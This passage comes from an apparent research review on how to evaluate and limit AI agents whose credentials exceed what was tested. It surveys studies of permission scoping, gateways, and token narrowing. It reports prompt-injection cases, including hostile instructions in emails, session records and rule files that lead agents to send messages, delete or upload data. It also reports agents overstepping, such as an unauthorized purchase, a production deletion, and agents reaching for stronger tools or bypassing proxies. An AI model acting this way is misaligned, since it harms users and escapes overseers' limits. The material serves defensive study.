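*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Its model consists of "capabilities" (functions such as querying a database), rules by which some capabilities together produce another, and a list of forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden one. The proof needs only two ordinary capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and a rule that together they produce a forbidden capability, f. Each is safe alone because the rule requires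 both, so combining two safe sets can give an unsafe one. This could not happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because whatever the combined set produced would already follow from one of the two sets.

The proof is sound but relies on strong assumptions. One is that someone knows all the rules and has listed everything forbidden, whereas an evaluator usually discovers dangerous combinations by testing. Another is that a system never loses a capability once it has it, although tokens expire and administrators withdraw access. Finally, the model covers only what a system could do, and an agent may hold both permissions for years without combining them. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on separate checks, but doesn't estimate how likely harm is.

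Spera acknowledges that the observation has long been known in logic and computer security, but argues that it matters in practice because 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences contained a step that required several prerequisites to be met together. Most of these steps may be harmless, since booking a trip also involves them. One team labelled both datasets, and a planned replication on two others is unfinished.

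Another of the paper's theorems, that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, is wrong. In the three-part example, u₂ adds one capability when the system has nothing else, but two when the system already has u₁, because u₂ then also unlocks f. The error doesn't affect the proof about safety, but it undermines the paper's guarantee for a method of choosing which capabilities to add.

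*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) identifies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, in public collections that create a risk when combined. One skill retrieves records of an agent's past sessions, and another, by a different developer, sends messages on Slack. The researchers' scanner reported no problem with either skill alone. When an agent has both, a hostile instruction in an old record can lead it to send a message its user never authorized. In a sandbox, GPT-5.2-Codex followed such an instruction in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. At that rate, a single run with GPT-5.2-Codex would have about an 83% chance of missing the problem.

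The scanner identified only two such combinations among 1,587 skills. The true number is unknown and the scanner may have missed some, but the result gives no reason to think that most pairs are dangerous. It supports starting with pairs in which one operation reads private or untrusted material and the other sends something out.

### What full coverage would leave open

If the evaluators added tests until the invoice agent had used all 40 operations, permission coverage would be 100%, even if the agent had used each operation only once. But a single clean run of an operation leaves the upper bound on its failure rate at 95%, and 40 separate runs might not include any of the 780 pairs of operations.

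Full coverage would also provide little evidence of restraint. An agent that deletes a duplicate supplier record on request has exercised the deletion permission, but it might still delete another supplier's record without being asked, perhaps to get past an error.

Agents can act unsafely in new situations even when they use familiar tools. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned the cases in three safety benchmarks into rules that prevented the unsafe behaviour in those cases. They added the rules to the agents' prompts and generated new scenarios with the same tools and environments. They report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviours remained, in tests mainly of older and cheaper models. GPT-5 still acted unsafely in 6.6% to 13.4% of the new scenarios across five environments.

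A language model wrote the scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. But since the scenarios needed no new tools, evaluators could not have found the failures just by raising tool coverage.

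## What a release decision can conclude about untested access

A company that releases an agent infers from its evaluation that the agent will behave about as well in the live configuration as it did in the tested one. This inference depends on the two configurations being alike in everything that affects how often the agent causes harm and how serious the harm is. Test results can't establish that they are alike, because the results come from only one of them. The company has to compare the configurations themselves, including their credentials.

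### From the tested configuration to the live one

Suppose the invoice agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, using a token that can only read. The result supports a claim about reading invoices, but not about the payments and deletions that the live token also permits. The test may even have hidden a problem. If the agent tried to delete a supplier, the service refused the request and the supplier remained, so an evaluator who checked only the outcome would have recorded a pass, even though the same request would succeed with the live token.

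The effect of untested operations can be written as a formula. Let q be the probability that the agent uses an untested operation while handling a live request. Let h₁ be the probability of harm when it uses only tested operations, and h₂ the probability of harm when it uses an untested one. Then:

probability of harm = (1 − q) × h₁ + q × h₂

The 300 clean runs with the read-only token put an upper limit of about 1% on h₁ for requests like those in the test. They put no limit on q or h₂, because the agent could not successfully use the other operations.

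A test would support a stronger conclusion if all 40 operations were available and worked as they do in the live service. If the agent then completed 300 runs without harm, the overall probability of harm on similar requests would be below about 1%, even if the agent never used 31 of the operations, because it could have misused them in any run. But the result would not show what the agent does with those operations when a service fails or an email contains hostile instructions.

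Test results are a better guide to a release with narrower access than to one with wider access. An agent tested with 40 operations and released with 8 of them cannot do anything through its token that it couldn't do in the test. Its behaviour may still change, because the service will refuse some of its requests, and agents in ToolPrivBench often turned to stronger tools after an error. The company should therefore repeat at least some of the tests after it narrows the token.

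One release can also have several live configurations, such as one for clerks and one with wider access for managers. The company could release the agent to clerks and withhold it from managers until it has tested the wider access. A developer that offers one model to different groups of customers under different restrictions could do the same.

### Three treatments for an unexercised permission

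A company can deal with an untested permission by testing it, removing it, or showing that the agent cannot use it without a further check. Testing gives an estimate of h₂. Removing every untested permission reduces q to zero if the agent has no other way to perform those operations. A check, such as a person's approval, still lets the agent request the operation but can stop a harmful request before it takes effect.

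The check has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without its user's consent after being asked only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases. The training may have made such purchases rarer, but it did not prevent this one. A payment service that held every purchase for the user's approval would have stopped this purchase.

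The check also has to cover every route to the operation. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API. Evaluators can test a check by sending the service a request through each known route and confirming that the service holds or refuses it. This test doesn't require running the agent, so it is quick to repeat.

### How aviation treats untested code

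Aircraft software offers a useful comparison, because its developers must account for code that their tests did not run. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its Advisory Circular 20-115D, recognizes a standard called DO-178C as an acceptable way to show that airborne software complies with its regulations. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the software's requirements and, for all but the less critical software, measure which parts of the code those tests ran. They then have to find out why the tests missed the rest:

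| Why the tests missed the code | What the engineers do | Equivalent for an agent's permission |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tests is incomplete | Add the missing tests | Test the permission |
| The requirements leave out something the software has to do | Correct the requirements and add tests | Add the operation to the job's description and test it |
| The code serves no requirement | Remove it | Remove the permission |
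| The code is deliberately inactive in this aircraft | Show that it cannot run by accident | Show that the agent cannot use the permission without a further check |

The comparison with aircraft software is imperfect. Engineers can delete a line of code, but an administrator can remove a permission only if the outside service lets customers withdraw it separately. A single test also shows less about an agent, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time, while aircraft software should do the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state.

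The aviation rule is useful because it requires developers to explain every gap in coverage. A company could reasonably release an agent tested on few of its permissions if it could show that the agent cannot use the others without a check. It would have a weaker case for releasing an agent tested on 95% of its permissions if the remaining 5% included the right to delete suppliers, with no explanation for leaving that right untested.

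### Applying the treatments to the invoice agent

The invoice agent's token permits 40 operations, of which the evaluation used 9 and the job needs 8. The company could treat them as follows:

| Operations | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and tested | 7 | Keep them |
| Needed but not tested | 1 | Test it, or require a clerk's approval |
| Tested but not needed | 2 | Remove them |
| Neither needed nor tested | 30 | Remove them, or put a check in front of any that the service cannot remove separately |

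The only operation the agent needs but wasn't tested on is cancelling a duplicate payment, which happens twice a year. After 30 clean test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.5%, or about one failure every five years. After 300 clean runs, it would be 1%, or one failure every fifty years. But approving two cancellations a year would take a clerk only a few minutes, so the company might prefer a small number of tests and a permanent approval step. An approval step would be harder to justify for reading invoices, which the agent does all day.

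The company may be unable to remove access to the other 32 operations if the accounting service offers only one broad scope. It would then need a check outside the agent, such as a program that holds the token and rejects requests for anything except the 8 tested operations.

Some developers may object that exhaustive testing is impossible. They are right, but the three treatments do not require it. Each permission needs an explanation, and for most of the invoice agent's permissions the explanation would be that the company removed them. This also reduces the number of tests:

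| | 40 operations | 8 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to test each operation 300 times | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Pairs of operations | 780 | 28 |
| Runs to test each pair 300 times | 234,000 | 8,400 |

The 8 operations can still involve any amount, supplier or instruction, and evaluators will have to choose which combinations to test. The company also still needs a complete list of the agent's access, because it can't explain a permission it doesn't know about.

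### Testing with the widest access

Evaluators disagree about how much access an agent should have in a test. One approach is to give it the widest access it could plausibly obtain. An evaluation with only staging credentials, for example, could not have shown what the PocketOS agent would do with a token for the whole account. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities also supports this approach because it includes access a system could gain for itself.

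Testing with wide access particularly suits a company that develops a model and sells it to others. The company does not choose its customers' credentials and may never see them, so a test with one narrow token would represent few of the model's eventual uses.

Testing an agent with the widest possible access is hard to define, because that access has no obvious limit once the agent has a shell and an internet connection. Evaluators would also have to simulate many of the dangerous operations, which would make the test less realistic. And the agent may fail on an operation that it will never be able to perform after release. If an invoice agent misuses an administrator's override in such a test, the company learns that it should withhold the override, but not that the agent is unfit to read invoices.

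### Testing exactly what will be deployed

A company that knows its own credentials can test the agent with the same access it will have after release. The conclusion then depends much less on assuming that the tested and released configurations are alike. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes READY, a Scale AI method that follows this approach. It evaluates an agent together with a rule for when a person reviews the agent's work.

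The researchers demonstrated READY on audits of hospital records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and r is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers assumed r was 90% rather than measuring it, so their results depend on that assumption.

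They ran 16 systems on 750 cases. For each system, they used half the cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review, then fixed it and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reached the target of 76%. Four of the results show how this differs from ranking systems by accuracy:

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower confidence bound | Qualified |
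|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either, and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but 375 cases were too few to support the claim that it met the target. The researchers had chosen every threshold to exceed the target by five percentage points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds they tried qualified with that margin, but only 46% would have qualified without it. A company that adjusts its access limits until the agent passes a set of tests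 faces the same problem, and should confirm the result on new tests.

Chatrath and colleagues treat qualification as a claim about one configuration. A company that changes only its target or its assumption about reviewers can recalculate the result from existing records, but it has to run the agent again after a material change to the agent, harness, environment or tools. That list doesn't mention credentials, though a token with broader permissions should count as a change to the environment, which the paper defines to include the systems available to the agent. But someone would have to notice the change, and a token can gain permissions while the tools stay the same.

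The hospital audit agent is also an easier case than an agent that makes changes. It retrieves records and writes a report, so a clinician can correct a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. If the invoice agent deletes a supplier during a task, reviewing its final answer comes too late to prevent the deletion. READY allows for approvals during a run, but these change what the agent does next, so evaluators have to run the agent with the approvals in place. The hospital study did not test this, and its measure of reliability counts every failure equally, although READY lets a company add a separate limit on severe losses.

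### Relying on enforced limits

A company can also accept that its tests are limited and rely on restricting the agent's access. Stix and colleagues argue for this approach to the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI system. They point out that researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to such a loss, how those abilities combine, and at what level they become dangerous. A company can restrict access before these questions are answered.

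For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires it, considering every action it could enable, and using permissions to limit those actions. They also recommend reviewing these decisions at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

They are mainly concerned with threats to national security, but the argument also applies to ordinary software. If the invoice agent's token does not permit deletion, the accounting service will refuse a deletion request whether the agent misread an instruction, followed an attacker's email or was trying to get past an error, so evaluators don't have to predict the cause.

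Enforced limits do not help with permissions the agent needs. An agent that pays invoices can pay the wrong supplier, but it cannot do its job without the right to make payments. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limits make a system less useful and that companies will have growing incentives to relax them. They also think more advanced systems might persuade people to grant more access, or might find ways around the limits. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, which proposes controls based on what an agent can do, warns that significant risk may remain even after a company applies several of them.

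For the invoice agent, the better course is for the company to remove or block the 32 unneeded operations, then test the 8 needed ones in the configuration it will deploy, with the same credentials. If the agent also has a shell or can read files on a shared machine, the company should add a test with wider access, because the company's list of credentials the agent can reach may be incomplete.

### MLCommons' draft levels

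An industry consortium called MLCommons has proposed a common scale for these decisions. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, set out six levels for an agent's reliability at a particular task:

| Level | Name | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Research grade | Early evidence that it may be able to do the task |
| R1 | Capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances |
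| R2 | Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3 | Confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private data, obtains consent for serious actions and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4 | Secure | It resists attacks and misuse |
| R5 | Reliable | It meets the remaining requirements, such as being predictable |

MLCommons would develop tests for a level only once agents had reached the one below, which saves effort on agents that cannot do the task at all. R2 is meant to save more effort because, according to McGregor and colleagues, defining an agent's supported tasks spares testers from testing everything the agent might do.

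That reasoning is sound only if the agent cannot go beyond those tasks. The draft proposes to test this with requests outside the agent's role, such as asking an airline's booking agent for concert tickets. An agent that refuses has shown that it recognizes an unsuitable request, but it may still have a token that can cancel every passenger's flight. The agents in ToolPrivBench used stronger tools while carrying out requests within their role, so such a test would have missed that behaviour. The R3 requirements for consent and unusual circumstances are more relevant to that behaviour.

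In the December 2025 draft, no agent had definitively reached the threshold for R1 testing in any of the four tasks considered: airline booking, retail orders, telephone support and running a vending machine. McGregor and colleagues thought the vending machine results might justify R1 testing. They also expect companies to run their own acceptance tests on the agents that do well. Companies would still need those tests at any level, because a shared benchmark cannot include each company's credentials.

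### What EU and US rules require

The main EU and US rules on this subject cover how developers evaluate the most advanced models and what happens when someone changes a system after its assessment. They do not require a company to test every permission its agent holds.

The EU's rules on evaluating models are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). The chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", not the AI systems that companies build with them, and the Commission describes it as relevant to only a small number of providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter requires evaluators to use methods that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the provider expects people to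 use it. Evaluators can adapt measures such as tools and scaffolding.

A provider that expects customers to run its model as an agent should therefore test it with tools. This does not extend to testing the particular token that a customer later issues, which belongs to a system outside the chapter's scope. Providers can also comply with the law by means other than the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission begins enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

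The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) also has rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. An invoice agent would probably not be one of them. Article 43 requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

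A wider credential could meet this definition if it let the system do something the assessment had not considered. But the definition depends on what the provider foresaw, not on what it tested. If the provider's original plans listed all 40 operations and its tests used only 9, letting the agent use the other 31 might not count as a modification. The rule is therefore better suited to access added later than to access untested from the beginning.

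Companies also have more time before the high-risk rules apply. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

US federal agencies follow a comparable process for their own information systems, the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and authorizes the system to operate. A significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy, can lead to a new decision. This test depends on the change's effect and not on whether anyone planned it, so it fits a newly widened token better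 than the EU definition does. An agency would still have to decide whether a particular change was significant. If the token had been too broad since the first authorization, no change would trigger a new decision.

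## Cutting access down to what the job needs

The invoice agent's token permits 40 operations, but the job needs only 8. The company can enforce a limit in the agent's instructions, its list of tools, a program that checks each call, the credential or the accounting service. Each option leaves the agent a different way to do something the company did not intend.

### Where a limit can sit

| Place | Example for the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
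|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction never to delete a supplier | The agent may misread or ignore the instruction |
| Tool list | No deletion tool | Another tool may send the same request with the same token |
| Gateway, a program between the agent and its tools | The gateway rejects every deletion call | Requests that take another route, and harmful calls that the rules allow |
| Credential | A token without the right to delete | Misuse of the operations it still permits, and other credentials within reach |
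| Outside system | The accounting service delays every deletion by 48 hours | Harm from operations that the service does not delay |

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest safeguard to add, but it depends entirely on the model to follow it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on requests that left out details, such as the exact target. The agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs, and cues about how much damage an action could do barely reduced their readiness to act.

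A self-published study, *can is not may*, compared limiting agents with a prompt to limiting them with an external check. Under social pressure, agents limited only by a prompt took unauthorized actions 18.3% of the time, ranging from 1% to 40% depending on the model. The external check let none through. It blocks any action its rules do not authorize, so the design guaranteed this result, which is not evidence that someone can write the right rules.

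A simple gateway allows or blocks network addresses. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes such a gateway for testing coding agents, acknowledges that an agent can still use a permitted service for an unintended purpose, such as reading a published solution to its task. A gateway could inspect each request instead, but it would have to read encrypted traffic.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things a limit can cover: the tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments of a call, the data that comes back, and the access an agent passes to a sub-agent (a second agent it starts for part of the task). For the invoice agent, a limit on arguments could cap each payment at £5,000. A limit on data could remove bank details from search results when the agent needs only the supplier's name.

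### Why hiding a tool does not narrow the credential

If the developer removes the invoice agent's deletion tool but leaves the agent a shell that can read the token, the agent can still send a deletion request itself. The accounting service will accept the request because the token still carries all 40 granted permissions, G.

Removing a tool reduces the agent's access when a separate program holds the token and offers only fixed operations, and the agent has no other way to read or use the token. The developer has to check both conditions because neither appears in the tool list.

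Common software for building agents leaves a related gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer an agent, which the paper calls capability gating, but it found no default check of each call and its arguments before the tool runs. A developer who offers a payment tool and adds nothing else therefore sets no limit on the amount or recipient beyond those in the tool and the payment service.

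A sandbox isolates an agent from the rest of the machine but does not reduce the access its token grants. As the software vendor Permit.io points out in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a fully isolated agent with a broad GitHub token can still do everything the token permits on GitHub.

### Deriving permissions from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway that keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. The agent starts with no access. When it receives a request, it plans its calls and submits the plan. The gateway works out the smallest set of scopes that would permit those calls and asks the user to approve any that are new. The user can refuse a scope or allow it once, for the current session or always. The agent then gets a session token that works only with the gateway. The gateway checks each call against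 the approved scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the real credential.

To choose the scopes, MiniScope solves an optimization problem. Let x be 1 for each scope it selects and 0 for the others. It then minimizes

total cost = Σ cost(s) × x(s)

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose the invoice agent plans to read an invoice and look up its supplier, and the accounting service offers four scopes:

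| Scope | Operations | Permits reading the invoice | Permits looking up the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 3 | Yes | No |
| Read suppliers | 4 | No | Yes |
| Read all records | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Full access | 40 | Yes | Yes |

The first two scopes total 7, which is less than 9 or 40, so MiniScope would request those two. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would give the same answer here, but often fails when scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

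Counting operations can also give a bad answer. If the service had a "manage suppliers" scope with only three operations, one of them deletion, it would rank ahead of the read-only scope, which has four. Developers can replace the formula, and a sensible one would weight deletion much more heavily. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Either "manage suppliers" or "read suppliers" would be enough to look up a supplier, and neither contains all of the other's operations, so someone has to decide which is worse to grant.

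Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services. Six requested more than their advertised functions needed:

| Connector | Operations requested | Operations in the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google storage | 45 | 27 |
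| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

As of December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only functions, but their scopes also permitted changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took, not counting the time users took to answer. For tasks across several applications, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When a language model chose the scopes instead, the average was 20.50 seconds. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Language models wrote all the requests. The evaluation did not measure how many tasks the agent completed or how many attacks MiniScope stopped.

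The paper works through one attack. A user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to prompt the user for full access to Gmail, which the user can refuse. The protection fails if the user approves without reading the prompt. It also fails if the user has already granted full access and chosen "always allow", because MiniScope then doesn't prompt again.

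### Rules on tools and arguments

A scope for sending messages usually covers every recipient. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gateway with finer rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The email says to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. By the time the agent has found the account's name, Progent's policy is:

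| Tool | Calls the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Search emails | Only for Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week" |
| Read emails | Only the 20 most recent |
| Get Slack information | Any |
| Send a Slack message | Only to the user's own account |

Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. One of the 20 emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the call because no rule covers sending email, and returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task.

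Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first version from the user's words and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. Adding a tool for reading email does not, so it needs approval. An attacker may trick the model into proposing a rule for sending email, but cannot make the rule take effect without approval.

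The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. They did not measure whether Progent slowed the agents down.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects the policies that the language model wrote, not the guarantee against unapproved expansion. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that reviewer would have had little to do during a task.

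The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another. Progent cannot stop these, because booking either hotel is within the task. For the same reason, it could not stop the invoice agent from paying a false invoice if the policy allowed payments to that supplier. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a policy may permit a call when the evidence for it is out of date. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the limits. The comparison of policies should catch this, as long as whoever approves expansions refuses the change.

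Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy that carries the agent's traffic. The proxy is easier to install, but it misses built-in tools that don't go through it. An agent with a built-in shell and a token it can read could therefore bypass the proxy.

### Limits on what the tool itself does

A gateway can inspect the agent's call, but not what the tool does after receiving it. MCP servers often run on the user's own machine with all the user's rights, so a faulty or malicious server can read private files while answering a harmless call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a manifest for each server that declares the files, network addresses and secrets the server needs, much as an Android app declares its permissions. AgentBound then runs the server in a closed environment that enforces the manifest.

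For example, the manifest for a server that looks up places on Google Maps would permit connections to Google's map service but no access to the user's files. The researchers cite a malicious server of this type whose hidden code sends requests to a different address. The agent's call to the server looks normal, and a gateway like Progent would allow it, but the closed environment would block the server's connection to the other address.

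Each server needs a manifest, so the researchers generated manifests from source code for the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. According to the developers who replied, 80.9% were correct without changes, and the format could express every permission their servers needed. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds on average. It does not stop a server from misusing the permissions its manifest grants. For example, a mail server has to connect to the mail provider, so AgentBound would not stop it from sending the wrong email.

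A fixed manifest cannot account for differences between requests, but SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, does so for agent skills. In one of their examples, a skill called "deep-work" charts the user's working hours. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history.

SkillScope first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code and marks those that do not fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests, checks whether each one authorizes a marked step, and reruns the skill without that step to see whether the task still succeeds. Finally, it rewrites the skill so that an over-privileged step runs only when the request calls for it. It keeps the step because another request may need it.

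SkillScope found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (about 10%). On 200 skills that people had labelled, it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The rewriting reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, leaving about one in nine, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. But the rewriting changes only the skill, so an agent with a broad token could still perform the removed action for some other reason.

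### Tokens that expire and can only get narrower

Unlike the broad credentials in the designs above, a narrow credential needs no check in front of it, because the outside system refuses anything the credential doesn't permit. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades controls. Companies give employees access by role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. But *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. Noyan's design combines a limit on permissions for the agent's role, a classifier that reads the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. For the invoice agent, the list might prohibit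 changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier in the same task.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too broad to limit an agent to what its task needs. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob, but whose bank offers a scope that authorizes transfers in general. Under their proposal, submitting the task would authorize only the specific operations that the task implies, so the bank would have to check the amount and recipient as part of the authorization.

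An agent may also pass part of its access to a sub-agent. A safe system lets the token get narrower at each step and never wider. Tokens called macaroons do this with a keyed hash, a calculation that anyone with the key can do but nobody can reverse. It works as follows:

1. The accounting service uses its secret key to compute a signature, t₀, for a new token, and gives the token and t₀ to a program that manages the agents.
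2. The program adds a restriction, such as "read only", and uses t₀ as the key to compute a new signature, t₁, for that restriction.
3. It gives the agent the token, the restriction and t₁, but not t₀.
4. The agent can add a second restriction, such as "invoice 2041 only", and compute t₂ from t₁ before passing the token to a sub-agent.
5. When a request arrives, the service starts from its secret key, repeats the calculation with the listed restrictions and compares the result with the signature it received.

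The sub-agent cannot remove "read only" because creating a valid signature without it requires t₀, which nobody can calculate from t₁ or t₂. This protection fails if the agent can also read t₀ in a file on the same machine.

Other systems apply the same rule by keeping a central record. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software predicts a maximum set of permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so an attacker's text in the repository cannot affect that maximum. Sub-agents get their permissions from within the same set. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) states the rule as follows: "Approval may narrow this boundary, but issuance may not expand it."

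Expiry limits how long a token works, but it does little to prevent fast mistakes. By Crane's account, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and many tokens last an hour. Expiry is more useful against access the agent no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of exposure after an agent's last use of an authorization, shows that an agent may make only authorized calls and still hold permissions long after it last used them. Suppose the invoice agent uses its right to pay in the first minute of an hour-long task. A log of its calls would contain nothing improper, but for the other 59 minutes a hostile email could lead it to make another payment. Preventing this would require revoking the right after the first payment, since a one-hour expiry would come too late.

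An approval for a lasting action may be valid when the agent obtains it but out of date when the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that a system should check the approval again at that moment. If a clerk approves a payment at noon and someone changes the supplier's bank account at one o'clock, a payment that goes out at two needs a new approval, even if the token has not expired.

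### Finding out what the job needs

All these limits require a list of needed permissions, the set N. The log of a successful run is a starting point, but it includes every permission the agent chose to use, whether or not the task required it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records on the local machine, and the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't require the extra access. A program such as MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for the plan it receives, so a wasteful plan still gets broad access.

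A more direct method is to remove a permission and see whether the task still works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, built a system that does this for coding agents. Its purpose is to detect malicious rule files, which are instructions stored with a project that tell an agent how to work on it. In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells it to upload an archive to an outside machine first. Aletheia tests the file in five steps:

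1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside machine.
2. Aletheia runs the task with all three permissions and tests the resulting code.
3. It restores the project to its original state and removes one permission, such as the connection.
4. It checks that the connection is now impossible, in case another permission also allows it, and runs the same task with the same rule file.
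5. If the code passes the tests both times, the task did not need the permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

Aletheia then restores the connection and repeats the test for each of the other permissions. In the evaluation, it flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file on average.

If a task fails after evaluators remove a permission, the permission may still be unnecessary, because the agent might have failed by chance. Suppose the invoice agent completes a task 90% of the time with full access, and evaluators remove its 32 unneeded operations one at a time. About three of the 32 reruns would fail anyway, making those operations look necessary. If the evaluators ran each test three times and counted an operation as needed only when all three runs failed, the chance of this error would fall to 0.1% per operation,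 assuming independent runs. Repetition does not help if removing the permission also disables a tool that the task uses for something else, or if the agent sticks to a plan that needs the permission when another plan would work.

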